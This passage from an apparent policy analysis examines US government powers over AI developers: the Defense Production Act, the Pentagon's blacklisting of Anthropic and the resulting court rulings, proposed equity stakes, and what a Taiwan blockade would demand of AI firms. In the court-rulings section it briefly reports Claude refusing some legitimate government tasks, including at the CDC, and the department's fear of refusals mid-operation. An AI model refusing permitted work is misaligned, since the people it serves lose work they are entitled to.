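Trump called the accord "morally binding", but in practice it carries no penalty. The companies police themselves and have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as largely settled. The accord is therefore not state control, but it could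 make later control easier because Congress could adopt checks the companies have already accepted.

### Public shares in companies

The government already owns part of a major chipmaker. In August 2025 it agreed to take just under 10 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion. Most of the money came from grants not yet paid out under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which Congress passed to subsidize chip factories. The rest came from a program for secure military chips. The government took no seat on Intel's board and promised to vote with the board on most matters. Intel's dependence on federal money and goodwill probably gives officials more influence than the shares do.

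Trump has suggested doing something similar with AI developers. In early June 2026 he said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI would donate its shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to go further, and Anthropic was staying out. A month later Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, cited a Financial Times report that Altman was proposing that each leading developer give the government a 5 percent stake.

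OpenAI was reportedly seeking a $1.4 trillion valuation in September. At that valuation, a 5 percent stake would be worth $70 billion, about eight times what the government put into Intel. Such a stake would create a conflict of interest, as *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) points out. Officials who delayed a dangerous model would reduce the value of the government's shares, and they could raise that value by holding up a competitor. No completed deal with any of the three developers is public.

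### Steps taken without a war

| Measure | Legal basis | Does it bind developers? | Who decides | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State law | Yes | State officials enforce it | None |
| June order and August framework | The president's general authority | Not formally | The National Security Agency's director designates models | None in the order |
| Fable 5 restriction | Export controls | Yes | Commerce Department | None known in advance. Relaxed after 18 days |
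| Limit on GPT-5.6 | None, only a request | Not formally | The administration | Lifted after 12 days |
| September order | The president's general authority | No, only federal agencies | The president | None |
| Industry accord | None | No | The companies | None reported |
| Intel stake | CHIPS Act and military chip funds | Intel only, by contract | Commerce Department | None. The government can sell |
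| Stakes in AI developers | None yet | No, only proposed | Companies and the White House would negotiate | Not settled |

The United States' war with Iran does not explain these measures, although most of them appeared during it. A model's hacking ability prompted the June order, which mentions neither Iran nor a national emergency. The Intel deal and California's law came before the war.

Governments in the United States have taken the first three steps on the scale for reasons other than war. Reporting is compulsory under state law, access before release is formally voluntary, and the federal government has imposed a binding condition on release at least once. It has also become a part owner of a company, though only of a chipmaker.

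The government has not publicly claimed priority access to any AI company's computing capacity. The closest recent proposal was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China. The bill would have favored private customers rather than the government, and Congress left it out of the December 2025 defense law.

There are also no general federal security rules for developers' staff and model files. Companies that do classified work must vet the employees involved and protect the classified material, but they agree to those duties when they take the contract. California requires large developers to explain how they protect unreleased model weights but doesn't set a standard for that protection. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed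 models. The Trump administration dropped it that May, two days before companies had to comply.

The government has not seized an AI developer or its data centers either. Seizure would face the greatest legal obstacles, because the Defense Production Act's requisition power expired in 1953 and the Supreme Court's steel ruling still limits what a president can take without a statute.

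## How far the Defense Production Act reaches an AI developer

From 2023 until January 2025, the federal government used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report on their largest models. In February 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its model on the military's terms, but he never issued an order. No court has therefore ruled on how far the act reaches an AI developer, and the answer depends heavily on what the government demands.

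### The 2023 reporting requirement

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, used the act's power to demand information. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological data, the threshold was 10²³.

The companies had to describe the training and how they protected it from hackers. They also had to report who held the model's weights and what happened in red-team tests, in which people try to make a model do something dangerous. Owners of computing clusters that could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations a second had to report too. A cluster running at that speed would reach the main threshold in about 12 days.

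The Commerce Department surveyed developers in early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule that September. Each quarter, a company would tell the department whether it had crossed a threshold or planned to within six months. The department would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. Officials expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies. The rule would not have let the department stop or change a model.

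Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that even this modest use of the act drew sharp Republican criticism as "overreach". The main legal objection was that the act lets officials gather information to administer it, but Biden was not planning to ration AI models or order companies to build them. On this view, he was using a military supply law to regulate the safety of commercial products without authorization from Congress.

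But the act also allows the president to collect information for studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department argued that the military would come to depend on advanced models, so the department needed to know who could build them and whether they were secure and reliable. It had surveyed other industries under the same clause for decades. Its argument is a good one for asking developers about training plans and computing clusters, but a weaker one for asking about red-team results, although a military buyer has obvious reasons to want those too.

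No court settled the question before Trump revoked the order, and the department never finished the rule. But the act still lets the president demand information, so a later president could require the reports again without asking Congress.

### The ultimatum to Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using versions of Anthropic's Claude model built for national security work since March 2025. That July it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

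The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts of what followed. In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI makes possible.

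Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said the department had other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to serve the military without the two restrictions.

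These threats are hard to reconcile. A company is a supply chain risk if its product is too dangerous to use, but compelling the company to supply that product only makes sense if the military needs it. Rozenshtein and the district court both made this criticism.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, though he expected the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. Lawfare wrote that the administration had "apparently dropped" the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

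Hegseth did not explain the switch, but there are three likely reasons. The department could buy from other developers, so it had little need to compel Anthropic. An order under the act would also have put an untested reading of the law before a judge. Finally, exclusion was a much heavier penalty. The maximum fine for disobeying a priority order is still $10,000, while Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic estimates its lost business in the billions of dollars.

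### The court rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in a different court for each. The California court struck down the designation under one law on 27 August 2026. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld it under the other on 25 September, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

The district court found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the bans. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries was still negotiating with Amodei and told him "we are very close here".

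Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the appeals court's majority, took the department's worries more seriously. Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and some of them had stopped government users from completing tasks. Katsas reasoned that the department could reasonably fear a refusal during an operation. He held that the department had excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term, not for its opinions.

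Some of the evidence for that fear looks weak given the California court's findings. Claude refused some prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The department also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but Amodei had already confirmed that the company did not object.

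The wording of the two laws explains part of the disagreement. The law in the California case covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, a term that hardly fits an American company with a top secret clearance. The law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person". But the difference in wording doesn't explain why the courts disagreed about free speech.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon, arguing that a critical supplier cannot reserve control over lawful military uses of its technology. His think tank, the America First Policy Institute, generally supports Trump, and he filed a brief for the government. Yet he accepts that a company may "decline its business", a choice that a compulsory order under Title I would take away.

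The war with Iran, though limited, probably made judges in Washington more cautious about restraining the government, even though Congress had given the government no new power. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against having to manage how the department obtained vital AI technology "during an active military conflict".

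On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full appeals courts rarely rehear cases.

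### Four demands under the Defense Production Act

Both rulings concern what the government may refuse to buy, so they do not settle what it may force a company to sell. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, argued the day after the ultimatum that the answer depends on whether the government wants an existing product or a new one. The table uses his distinction and adds a demand for the model files.

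| Demand | Example | Closest legal category |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the government first | Answer the military's requests before a bank's | Priority |
| Sell the existing model on the government's terms | Supply Claude without the ban on autonomous weapons | Disputed. Probably an existing product, which the government can demand |
| Retrain the model | Build a version of Claude that no longer refuses certain military tasks | New product |
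| Hand over the model files | Give the military the weights to keep, copy and change | Requisition |

#### Serving the government first

Requiring an AI developer to fill a rated order before its other orders would be an ordinary use of Title I. Suppose a developer's data centers can answer 1,000 requests a second and its customers have booked all of that capacity. A rated order for 200 requests a second would leave 800 for everyone else. Agencies already use priority ratings for software and computing services, so a developer would have little chance of successfully arguing that the act doesn't cover AI.

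Anthropic's better argument is that a rating only changes an order's place in the queue. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may normally reject a rated order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale. On that reading, the military would get Claude sooner but still under Anthropic's restrictions. A company may also normally reject an order for something it makes only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. This could protect the unreleased models that leading developers keep for themselves. But the Commerce Department can override these exceptions.

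#### Selling the existing model on the government's terms

Hegseth most likely wanted this in February. The government's best argument is that Claude without the two restrictions is the same product under a different contract. The district court's findings support that argument, although Anthropic won the case. They describe the military's usage policy as a purely contractual limit that Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means. Removing it would not change the model. Title I also lets the president allocate services "upon such conditions" as he considers necessary or appropriate, which could include conditions on how a company sells them.

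Anthropic could answer that its restrictions are part of the service. It has never sold any customer a version that permitted mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, so the government would be asking for a product that does not exist. Anthropic could also rely on the *major questions doctrine*, under which courts expect Congress to speak clearly before they let the executive claim vast powers. The Supreme Court recently used it against Trump's emergency tariffs. An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said no government had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service.

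Rozenshtein thinks the allocation clause's breadth arguably favors the government, and he is probably right. Anthropic had already relaxed many of its terms for the military, which makes it harder to argue that the terms are inseparable from the product. But the clause is a weak legal basis for such a novel order, because the government has barely used it since the Korean War and courts have said little about what "conditions" can include.

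Willfully refusing such an order can lead to prison, so a developer would probably obey under protest and ask a court within days to suspend it.

#### Retraining the model

An order to retrain Claude would be much harder to defend. The law firm Jones Walker distinguishes between compelling a company to supply a product and compelling it to remove safety features. The technology supports this distinction because, according to the district court, Anthropic cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and has to train a new model to replace it. The rules normally let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply.

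The government would still have a case. The act's definition of services includes the "development" of a critical technology item, which could describe training a model. Anthropic already builds special models for national security customers, so officials could present another one as a variation on an existing product. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest court, notes that some agencies believe they can make companies accept orders for things they don't normally make. But he argues that if Congress had intended agencies to have this power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law".

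The nearest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one such request because Congress had not granted the power. The FBI relied on a general law about court orders, so the government would have a stronger basis under the Defense Production Act. But the government would also face a newer objection, that choosing a model's values is speech and the First Amendment bars the government from dictating it. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects AI training in this way.

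Title I does not apply to employment contracts, so the government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude but could not make a particular researcher stay and do the work. If enough researchers resigned, the company might be unable to comply.

#### Handing over the model files

For some military systems, Anthropic already provides a finished model to the department or a contractor. After delivery, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what users ask. An order for another copy on the same terms would therefore look like a normal priority order.

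An order to give up the weights permanently, for the military to modify or pass to a rival developer, would be requisition, a power the act has lacked since 1953. Anthropic sells the use of its models, not ownership of them, so the order would take the company's most valuable property. Even if the government paid a fair price for the weights, the steel ruling makes it very risky for a president to take them without a statute.

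Government lawyers could try to fit the weights into the remaining titles by calling them "materials" for the president to allocate, since that term still includes technical information. But the current definition covers only information ancillary to the use of some other product, and the weights are themselves the product. The lawyers might also demand the weights under the information power, since the weights are a form of information. But that power exists to help officials administer the act, which is a very different purpose from running someone else's model. Even Biden's order required companies to report only who held the weights and how they protected them.

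The government might also try to use its power to seize plants under the Selective Service Act. But Congress wrote that power for factories, and it is unclear whether a "plant" would include software. Many developers also rent their data centers, so the government might seize a building that belongs to Amazon or Google and still face a dispute over the developer's files stored there.

### What H.R. 7688 would change for developers

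H.R. 7688, the House bill to rewrite the act, would require a declared emergency or disaster for some uses of Title I. A national emergency over Taiwan, which the president can declare alone, would satisfy that condition, provided the government used the power to address that emergency.

The bill would thus do little to protect a developer during a Taiwan crisis, and another clause could leave it worse off. The U.S. House text would let agencies waive the priority regulations to buy "critical technologies" faster. Its definition of that term follows the one used in foreign-investment review, which includes many export-controlled technologies and might well cover frontier models. The priority regulations give a developer its clearest grounds for refusing an order, which are that it does not sell the item or that the buyer rejects its usual terms. If an agency waived them, the developer would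 have to rely on broader and less certain arguments about free speech and what Congress meant in the act.

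## What a bounded Taiwan crisis would demand of AI companies

The powers a president used on AI developers in a Taiwan crisis would depend on what the crisis made scarce or urgent. A *bounded Taiwan crisis* is a confrontation over Taiwan that stays limited in aims, area and length and does not become a general war.

The aims are limited if Beijing wants a concession or a small outlying island rather than Taiwan itself, and Washington wants only to stop Beijing. The area is limited if the fighting stays on and around Taiwan, its outlying islands and the Chinese coast opposite. A reasonable limit on length is one year for the acute phase. A blockade meant to force Taipei into talks could meet all three conditions, but an invasion would fail the first. The Korean War was limited in its means and, for most of its course, in its aims, but it lasted three years, which is too long to count as bounded.

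### The crises of 1954, 1958 and 1995

The first Taiwan Strait crisis began in September 1954, when Chinese artillery started shelling Kinmen, a Nationalist-held island a few miles from the mainland. Communist forces took one small island group the following January, and the shelling stopped in May 1955. The second crisis began when the shelling resumed on 23 August 1958, and American warships escorted supply convoys to Kinmen until Beijing announced a pause on 6 October. The third began in July 1995, when China fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan after Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, visited the United States. It ended in March 1996, after President Bill Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups to the area and Taiwan held its first direct presidential election.

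All three fit the definition, although 1958 fits only if just the acute phase counts. After the pause, China kept shelling Kinmen on alternate days until 1979.

| Crisis | Acute phase | Treaty | Deployments | Domestic law | New powers over industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–1955 | 8 months | Mutual defense treaty with Taiwan, in force until 1980 | An American military command on Taiwan until 1979 | Formosa Resolution, which let the president use force to defend Taiwan. Repealed in 1974 | None |
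| 1958 | 6 weeks | None | Nike air-defense missiles, later handed to Taiwan | None | None |
| 1995–1996 | 8 months | None, though the United States and Japan revised their defense guidelines in 1997 | No permanent ones | A resolution with no legal force | None |

Congress renewed the Defense Production Act in August 1955 and added a reserve of business executives, but the act was due to expire that summer anyway.

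These crises are weak evidence that the next one would also leave industry alone. Taiwan's main exports in the 1950s were sugar and rice, and in 1996 American companies still made many of their most advanced chips at home. None of the three cut off anything American factories needed. In the 1950s the government also already had legal authority for priority ratings and allocation, so it had little reason to ask for more.

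People also learned only afterwards that these crises were bounded. In March 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons against military targets, and in 1958 American commanders had plans for atomic strikes on Chinese airfields. Officials in a new crisis would have to decide what they needed from AI companies while a general war still looked possible. Truman's planners faced the same uncertainty in December 1950 and prepared for the larger war.

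Fear of losing Taiwan's chips was enough to get subsidies through Congress in 2022 without a crisis. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in July, before Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taipei. Domino Theory's *The feedback loop driving the Taiwan crisis* recounts how China simulated a blockade after her visit in August. President Biden signed the act on 9 August, during the drills, and the Commerce Department restricted exports of AI chips to China in October. But the drills can't have caused Congress to pass the act, because it had done so the month before.

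### Taiwan's chips and the Arizona plants

According to the U.S. Commerce Department's *Taiwan Country Commercial Guide*, Taiwan has more than 90 percent of the world's leading-edge chip manufacturing and over 60 percent of the revenue of *foundries*, companies that make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC, which accounts for most of both, had no spare capacity in 2026 even without a crisis. The Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that TSMC turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. TSMC's most advanced production lines are booked through 2028.

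TSMC's factories in Arizona are growing, but slowly compared with demand:

| Arizona plant | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| First | Making 4-nanometer chips and increasing output |
| Second | Equipment due in late 2026, with volume production of 3-nanometer chips planned for the second half of 2027 |
| Third | Equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | Site preparation under way in July |
| Fifth | Construction began on 4 December, with no public date for production |

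The July details come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026), and the production target and the fifth plant come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). A smaller number of nanometers means a more advanced process. The newest AI chips from Nvidia and Google use the 3-nanometer process, so Arizona can make only older designs until late 2027. Apple is the Arizona site's first and largest customer (Evertiq, *TSMC breaks ground on fifth Arizona fab, unveils South Campus*, 2026), so much of the output goes into phones and computers.

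AI chips also need *advanced packaging*, which joins the processor to its memory, and most of that capacity is in Taiwan too. TSMC plans to add packaging capacity in Arizona.

TSMC's Arizona program has grown from $165 billion to $265 billion, and in a January 2026 trade agreement Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries (Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*). The Stimson Center still expects Taiwan to make most advanced chips for the foreseeable future. A new plant takes two to four years to build, so one started after a bounded crisis began would not be ready before the crisis ended.

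### Chinese exercises and American assessments

China held two large named exercises around Taiwan in 2025, Strait Thunder-2025A and Justice Mission 2025 (CSIS's *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025*). According to *PLA Justice Mission 2025 Further Rehearses Taiwan Invasion Operations* (Tang, 2026), the second, in late December, was about the size of earlier drills but went further in practicing for an invasion.

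In early November 2026 China sent out an even larger fleet without announcing an exercise. A Taiwanese security official cited in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say* (Lee and Blanchard, 2026) said the fleet had more than 100 vessels at its peak and seemed to be rehearsing a blockade, among other operations. *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t* (Yang, 2026) argues that it was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise.

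The air activity was less unusual. *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update* (Connell, 2026) counts 294 Chinese military flights around Taiwan that month, the most of any month in 2026 but 27 percent fewer than in November 2025. Taiwan detected none on 28 November, when it held local elections.

In their annual assessment in March, American intelligence agencies found that Beijing had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and had set no date for unification (Focus Taiwan, *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). The Pentagon had written in December 2025 that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027 (Army Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). These assessments are compatible because the first concerns plans and the second capability. On 5 December Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, played down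 2027 as a date but said of the Chinese that "their confidence is increasing" (Altman, *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, 2026).

These assessments are less useful for a bounded crisis than for an invasion. The intelligence agencies warned that a conflict would disrupt technology supply chains even if the United States stayed out, but The National Interest (2026) criticized them for hedging on which kind of Taiwan crisis is most likely. The kind of crisis matters a great deal to AI companies, because the seizure of an outlying island might not delay any chips.

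### How far chip supply could fall

The most relevant war game is *Lights Out?*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in July 2025 and reproduced by The Republic of Agora (2025). In its 2028 scenario, Chinese leader Xi Jinping chooses a blockade because sanctions work slowly, an invasion might fail, and seizing outlying islands could push Taiwan closer to the United States. CSIS ran 26 games, ranging from China boarding merchant ships to open war with the United States.

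A blockade would probably first hurt chip production by reducing Taiwan's power supply. Finished chips are small and leave by air, but the island imports nearly all its fuel by sea. Gas generates more than 40 percent of its electricity, and Taiwan stores less than two weeks' supply. The government could put chip plants ahead of other users, and coal and oil would last longer than gas, so chip output might drop in stages. If power failed suddenly, the plants would lose many unfinished wafers, which take three months or more to make.

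In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would reduce world output by about 5 percent in the first year, and a war by about 10 percent. The Baker Institute (2024) said a major chip disruption after a forced annexation could cost the world as much as the Second World War did, though that scenario goes well beyond a bounded crisis.

These estimates measure lost economic output, not computing power. The blockade games tracked ships, fuel and casualties, and the players did not have to decide whether a data center should serve the Navy or a bank. So there is no published range for how much computing power American AI companies would lose in a bounded crisis, or how much the government would want.

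The war with Iran is a useful comparison because it has also been limited. It closed the Strait of Hormuz and cut off a fifth of the world's liquefied natural gas, yet Epoch AI, a research group, concluded that even a long conflict there would probably not affect the growth of compute much unless it escalated dramatically. A crisis over Taiwan would be different because the chips are made there.

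### An illustrative shortage

This example uses invented quantities. American companies have 100 units of compute installed and expect to add another 100 within a year. A crisis cuts the new supply by 80 percent, so only 20 units arrive. The government gets priority on 15 of them.

The companies get 5 new units, for a total of 105, so their compute grows by 5 percent instead of doubling as planned. They fall 95 units short of their plan, 80 because of the crisis and 15 because of the government. The government's 15 units are an eighth of all the compute in the country but three-quarters of the new supply.

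An 80 percent fall is severe for a bounded crisis. If plants deliver evenly through the year, supply would have to stop for almost ten months to cause it. The table shows shorter interruptions, with the government taking 15 units in each case.

| Interruption | New units that arrive | New units left for companies | Companies' total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no government claim | 100 | 100 | 200 |
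| Six weeks | 88 | 73 | 173 |
| Six months | 50 | 35 | 135 |
| An 80 percent fall over the year | 20 | 5 | 105 |

So a crisis as short as the one in 1958 would slow the companies' growth but not stop it. The table assumes that plants return to full output at once, which is optimistic if they have lost power or staff. Bombed plants could be out of use for years, but a crisis that involved bombing them could hardly be called bounded.

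Doubling in a year is a cautious assumption. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*. If the companies had expected to triple theirs by adding 200 units, an 80 percent cut would leave 40 of those, and the government's claim would reduce that to 25.

The example probably overstates what the government would take. In a crisis lasting weeks or months, the armed forces would mostly run existing models for tasks such as sorting satellite images or planning supply routes. They could do this on the 100 units already installed, without waiting for new chips. Commercial demand could also fall if a blockade caused a recession.

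China would suffer as well. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war's main effect would be the loss of Taiwanese production for everyone, and that the United States might keep its lead in compute. A continued lead is plausible for a year or two because American companies already own far more chips, although China's own chip plants would keep running. The loss of Taiwanese production would also make the compute already installed in the United States much more valuable to the government.

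### What the government would need, and the powers it would use

A crisis would create at least four demands on AI companies, and the government has a different tool at hand for each.

| Demand | Power most likely to be used | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | Export controls, then priority ratings | Neither can make a factory in Taiwan produce |
| Computing capacity for military and intelligence work | Existing contracts, then priority ratings | Officials have no public estimate of what they would need |
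| Models that find or exploit software flaws | Contracts for access, and export controls on release | Keeping a model from attackers can also keep it from defenders |
| Protection of model files and staff | Contract terms and export controls | No general federal security standard for developers |

#### New AI chips

The quickest way to get more chips to American users would be to ban their sale abroad. The Commerce Department could do this by letter, and it would not have to pay the companies for lost sales. According to CNAS, export rules had a similar effect by accident in March 2026, when uncertainty about them held up sales of an older Nvidia chip to China and Nvidia moved its TSMC production capacity to newer chips that American firms had ordered. In a blockade there would be little production to move, so a ban would free only chips that were already finished. It would also take chips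 from allies whose help Washington wanted.

Priority ratings could reach TSMC's Arizona subsidiary. The Defense Department would place a rated order for servers, the server maker would pass the rating to Nvidia, and Nvidia would pass it to the plant, which would have to make the chips for that order before Apple's. Ratings on tank orders worked the same way in 1950. But the plant could supply only the kinds of chips it was equipped to make, and the rating would not bind TSMC in Taiwan.

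If the shortage lasted more than a few months, the government might have to allocate chips among data center owners, much as it divided up steel and copper in 1951. That would be a far bigger step, and it is unlikely in a crisis as short as past ones.

#### Computing capacity

Epoch AI points out that the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI compute. The Pentagon has had cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle since 2022, so it would probably ask them for more capacity before asking OpenAI or Anthropic. The cloud companies would have strong commercial and patriotic reasons to agree.

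Developers could still lose capacity, because they rent much of it from these companies. Suppose Amazon received a rated order for computing services and filled it with machines it had promised to Anthropic. Anthropic could not collect damages from Amazon, because a rule protects companies that obey such orders. The government could therefore slow a developer's next model without sending the developer an order.

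The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* similarly predicts a gradual path from reporting duties, through conditions on release, to priority access to AI hardware and "government-directed capacity allocation". It expects developers to remain privately owned, but the government to have priority in a crisis. Its list of triggers includes military dependence on AI models and a geopolitical shock, though its examples of shocks do not include a blockade of Taiwan. The prediction fits the American preference for contracts over ownership. The later steps are much less certain than the earlier ones, which the government has already begun to take.

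#### Models that find software flaws

In a confrontation over Taiwan, the United States and China would each want to get into the other's networks and protect their own. American agencies warned in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had gained access to power, water and transport systems in the United States so that they could disrupt those systems in a crisis. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency was already using Anthropic's Mythos model in June 2026 to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

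The government could act on this demand fastest, because it has already done so in peacetime. It could ask for a new model under the voluntary review, and if officials thought a planned public release was dangerous, the Commerce Department could restrict it within a day, as it did with Fable 5. A developer would find such an order very hard to contest while Chinese ships surrounded Taiwan.

But power companies, banks and software makers would need the same model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. A long restriction would leave many of them less well defended. Officials would therefore probably try to approve more users quickly, which would give them a say over which companies got the model first.

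#### Model files and staff

Stealing a leading model's weights would give China much of the benefit of American compute without the chips. A crisis would make theft more tempting and U.S. officials more worried about it. Officials could write stricter security terms into military contracts, and the three largest developers would probably accept them. Export controls could also cover the weights, as the Biden administration's abandoned rule would have done.

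Rules on staff would be more disruptive. Under export controls, showing restricted technology to a foreign national in California can count as an export to that person's country. The think tank MacroPolo found that about 38 percent of the top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. Many have since become citizens or permanent residents, whom these rules do not normally cover. A ban on the rest would still remove people from projects the government was relying on, and some might go to work in China.

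## Does the Korean precedent carry over to AI?

The argument that a bounded Taiwan crisis could leave lasting state control over AI has five premises:

1. A limited war produced the powers of 1950.
2. The powers outlasted the war.
3. They lasted for reasons common to many crises, and not only because the Soviet rivalry went on.
4. A bounded crisis over Taiwan would lead the government to take more control over AI companies.
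5. Those controls would share the features that made the Korean powers last.

The historical premises hold up fairly well once they are narrowed. The two about AI are forecasts, and the evidence for them is thinner.

### Did a limited war produce the powers of 1950?

A skeptic could argue that the Korean War affected only when the Defense Production Act passed, because the Soviet rivalry might have produced a similar act within a few years anyway. Congress copied much of the act from a 1942 law, and Nitze was counting on controls over scarce materials before officials expected to fight in Korea.

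In January 1947 Truman asked Congress for authority to allocate materials in a future emergency, but he still had no general power of that kind when North Korea invaded in 1950. Congress then gave it to him within 11 weeks. Probably nothing else that year would have changed its mind so fast.

But the war's limited scope probably mattered little. Congress passed the act when nobody knew how far the fighting would spread, and Truman used it fully only after China intervened and a world war looked possible. A Taiwan crisis would probably need to cause similar fear to have a similar effect. It would not need to be unusually long, since two of the three past crises in the strait lasted more than 11 weeks.

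### Did the powers outlast the war?

Four of the act's seven titles ended before the armistice, including those that let the government requisition property and cap prices. Title III later went unused for nearly two decades. Someone who considers all the 1950 powers, not just the survivors, could conclude that most powers created in a limited war disappear.

Still, the military uses priority ratings constantly, and dormant powers can come back, as the 1917 law on trade with enemies did in 1933. The premise is true if it means only that a limited war left some powers behind, mostly ones that few voters noticed. For AI, this narrower premise suggests that a military claim on computing capacity could last, but not that rationing or a takeover would.

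### Was the Soviet rivalry the real reason?

Benson Pham's *Arsenal of Democratic Cognition*, an essay in Hamiltonian Journal, attributes the survival of wartime agencies to the persistence of the threat. The War Production Board closed in 1945 because the war was over. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that Eisenhower's government created after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, lasted because the danger continued. By the same reasoning, the Korean War powers lasted because the Cold War continued.

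But price controls ended despite the same rivalry, and the Defense Production Act has outlasted the Soviet Union. Pham doesn't rely on the threat in his own proposal either. He wants a consortium to support *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Congress would have to renew the consortium every five years. To win those votes, he would follow the interest-group account of survival and spread the benefits among states with large power projects, defense districts and research universities.

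The rivalry did help, by keeping the military large enough to need priority ratings every day. But the choice between the two explanations would affect a forecast about Taiwan only if the crisis ended in a lasting settlement. After a bounded crisis, the United States and China would almost certainly still be rivals, so AI controls would have the same kind of support that the Soviet threat provided after 1953.

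### Would a bounded crisis call for control of AI?

The US government did not intervene in American industry during the earlier Taiwan crises, and in a new one it could meet many of its needs through existing contracts. Officials might even respond by helping AI companies. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a crisis exercise at the research organization RAND. Participants first learned that China had begun a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. They then heard that a leading American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government support. Participants often recommended investment and looser energy rules, and some looked for ways to give the companies classified data.

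Participants in the exercise who believed that the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. An official who held that belief during a blockade would have a strong reason to restrict models and exports at once. The exercise is only indirect evidence, because its scenario did not involve Taiwan.

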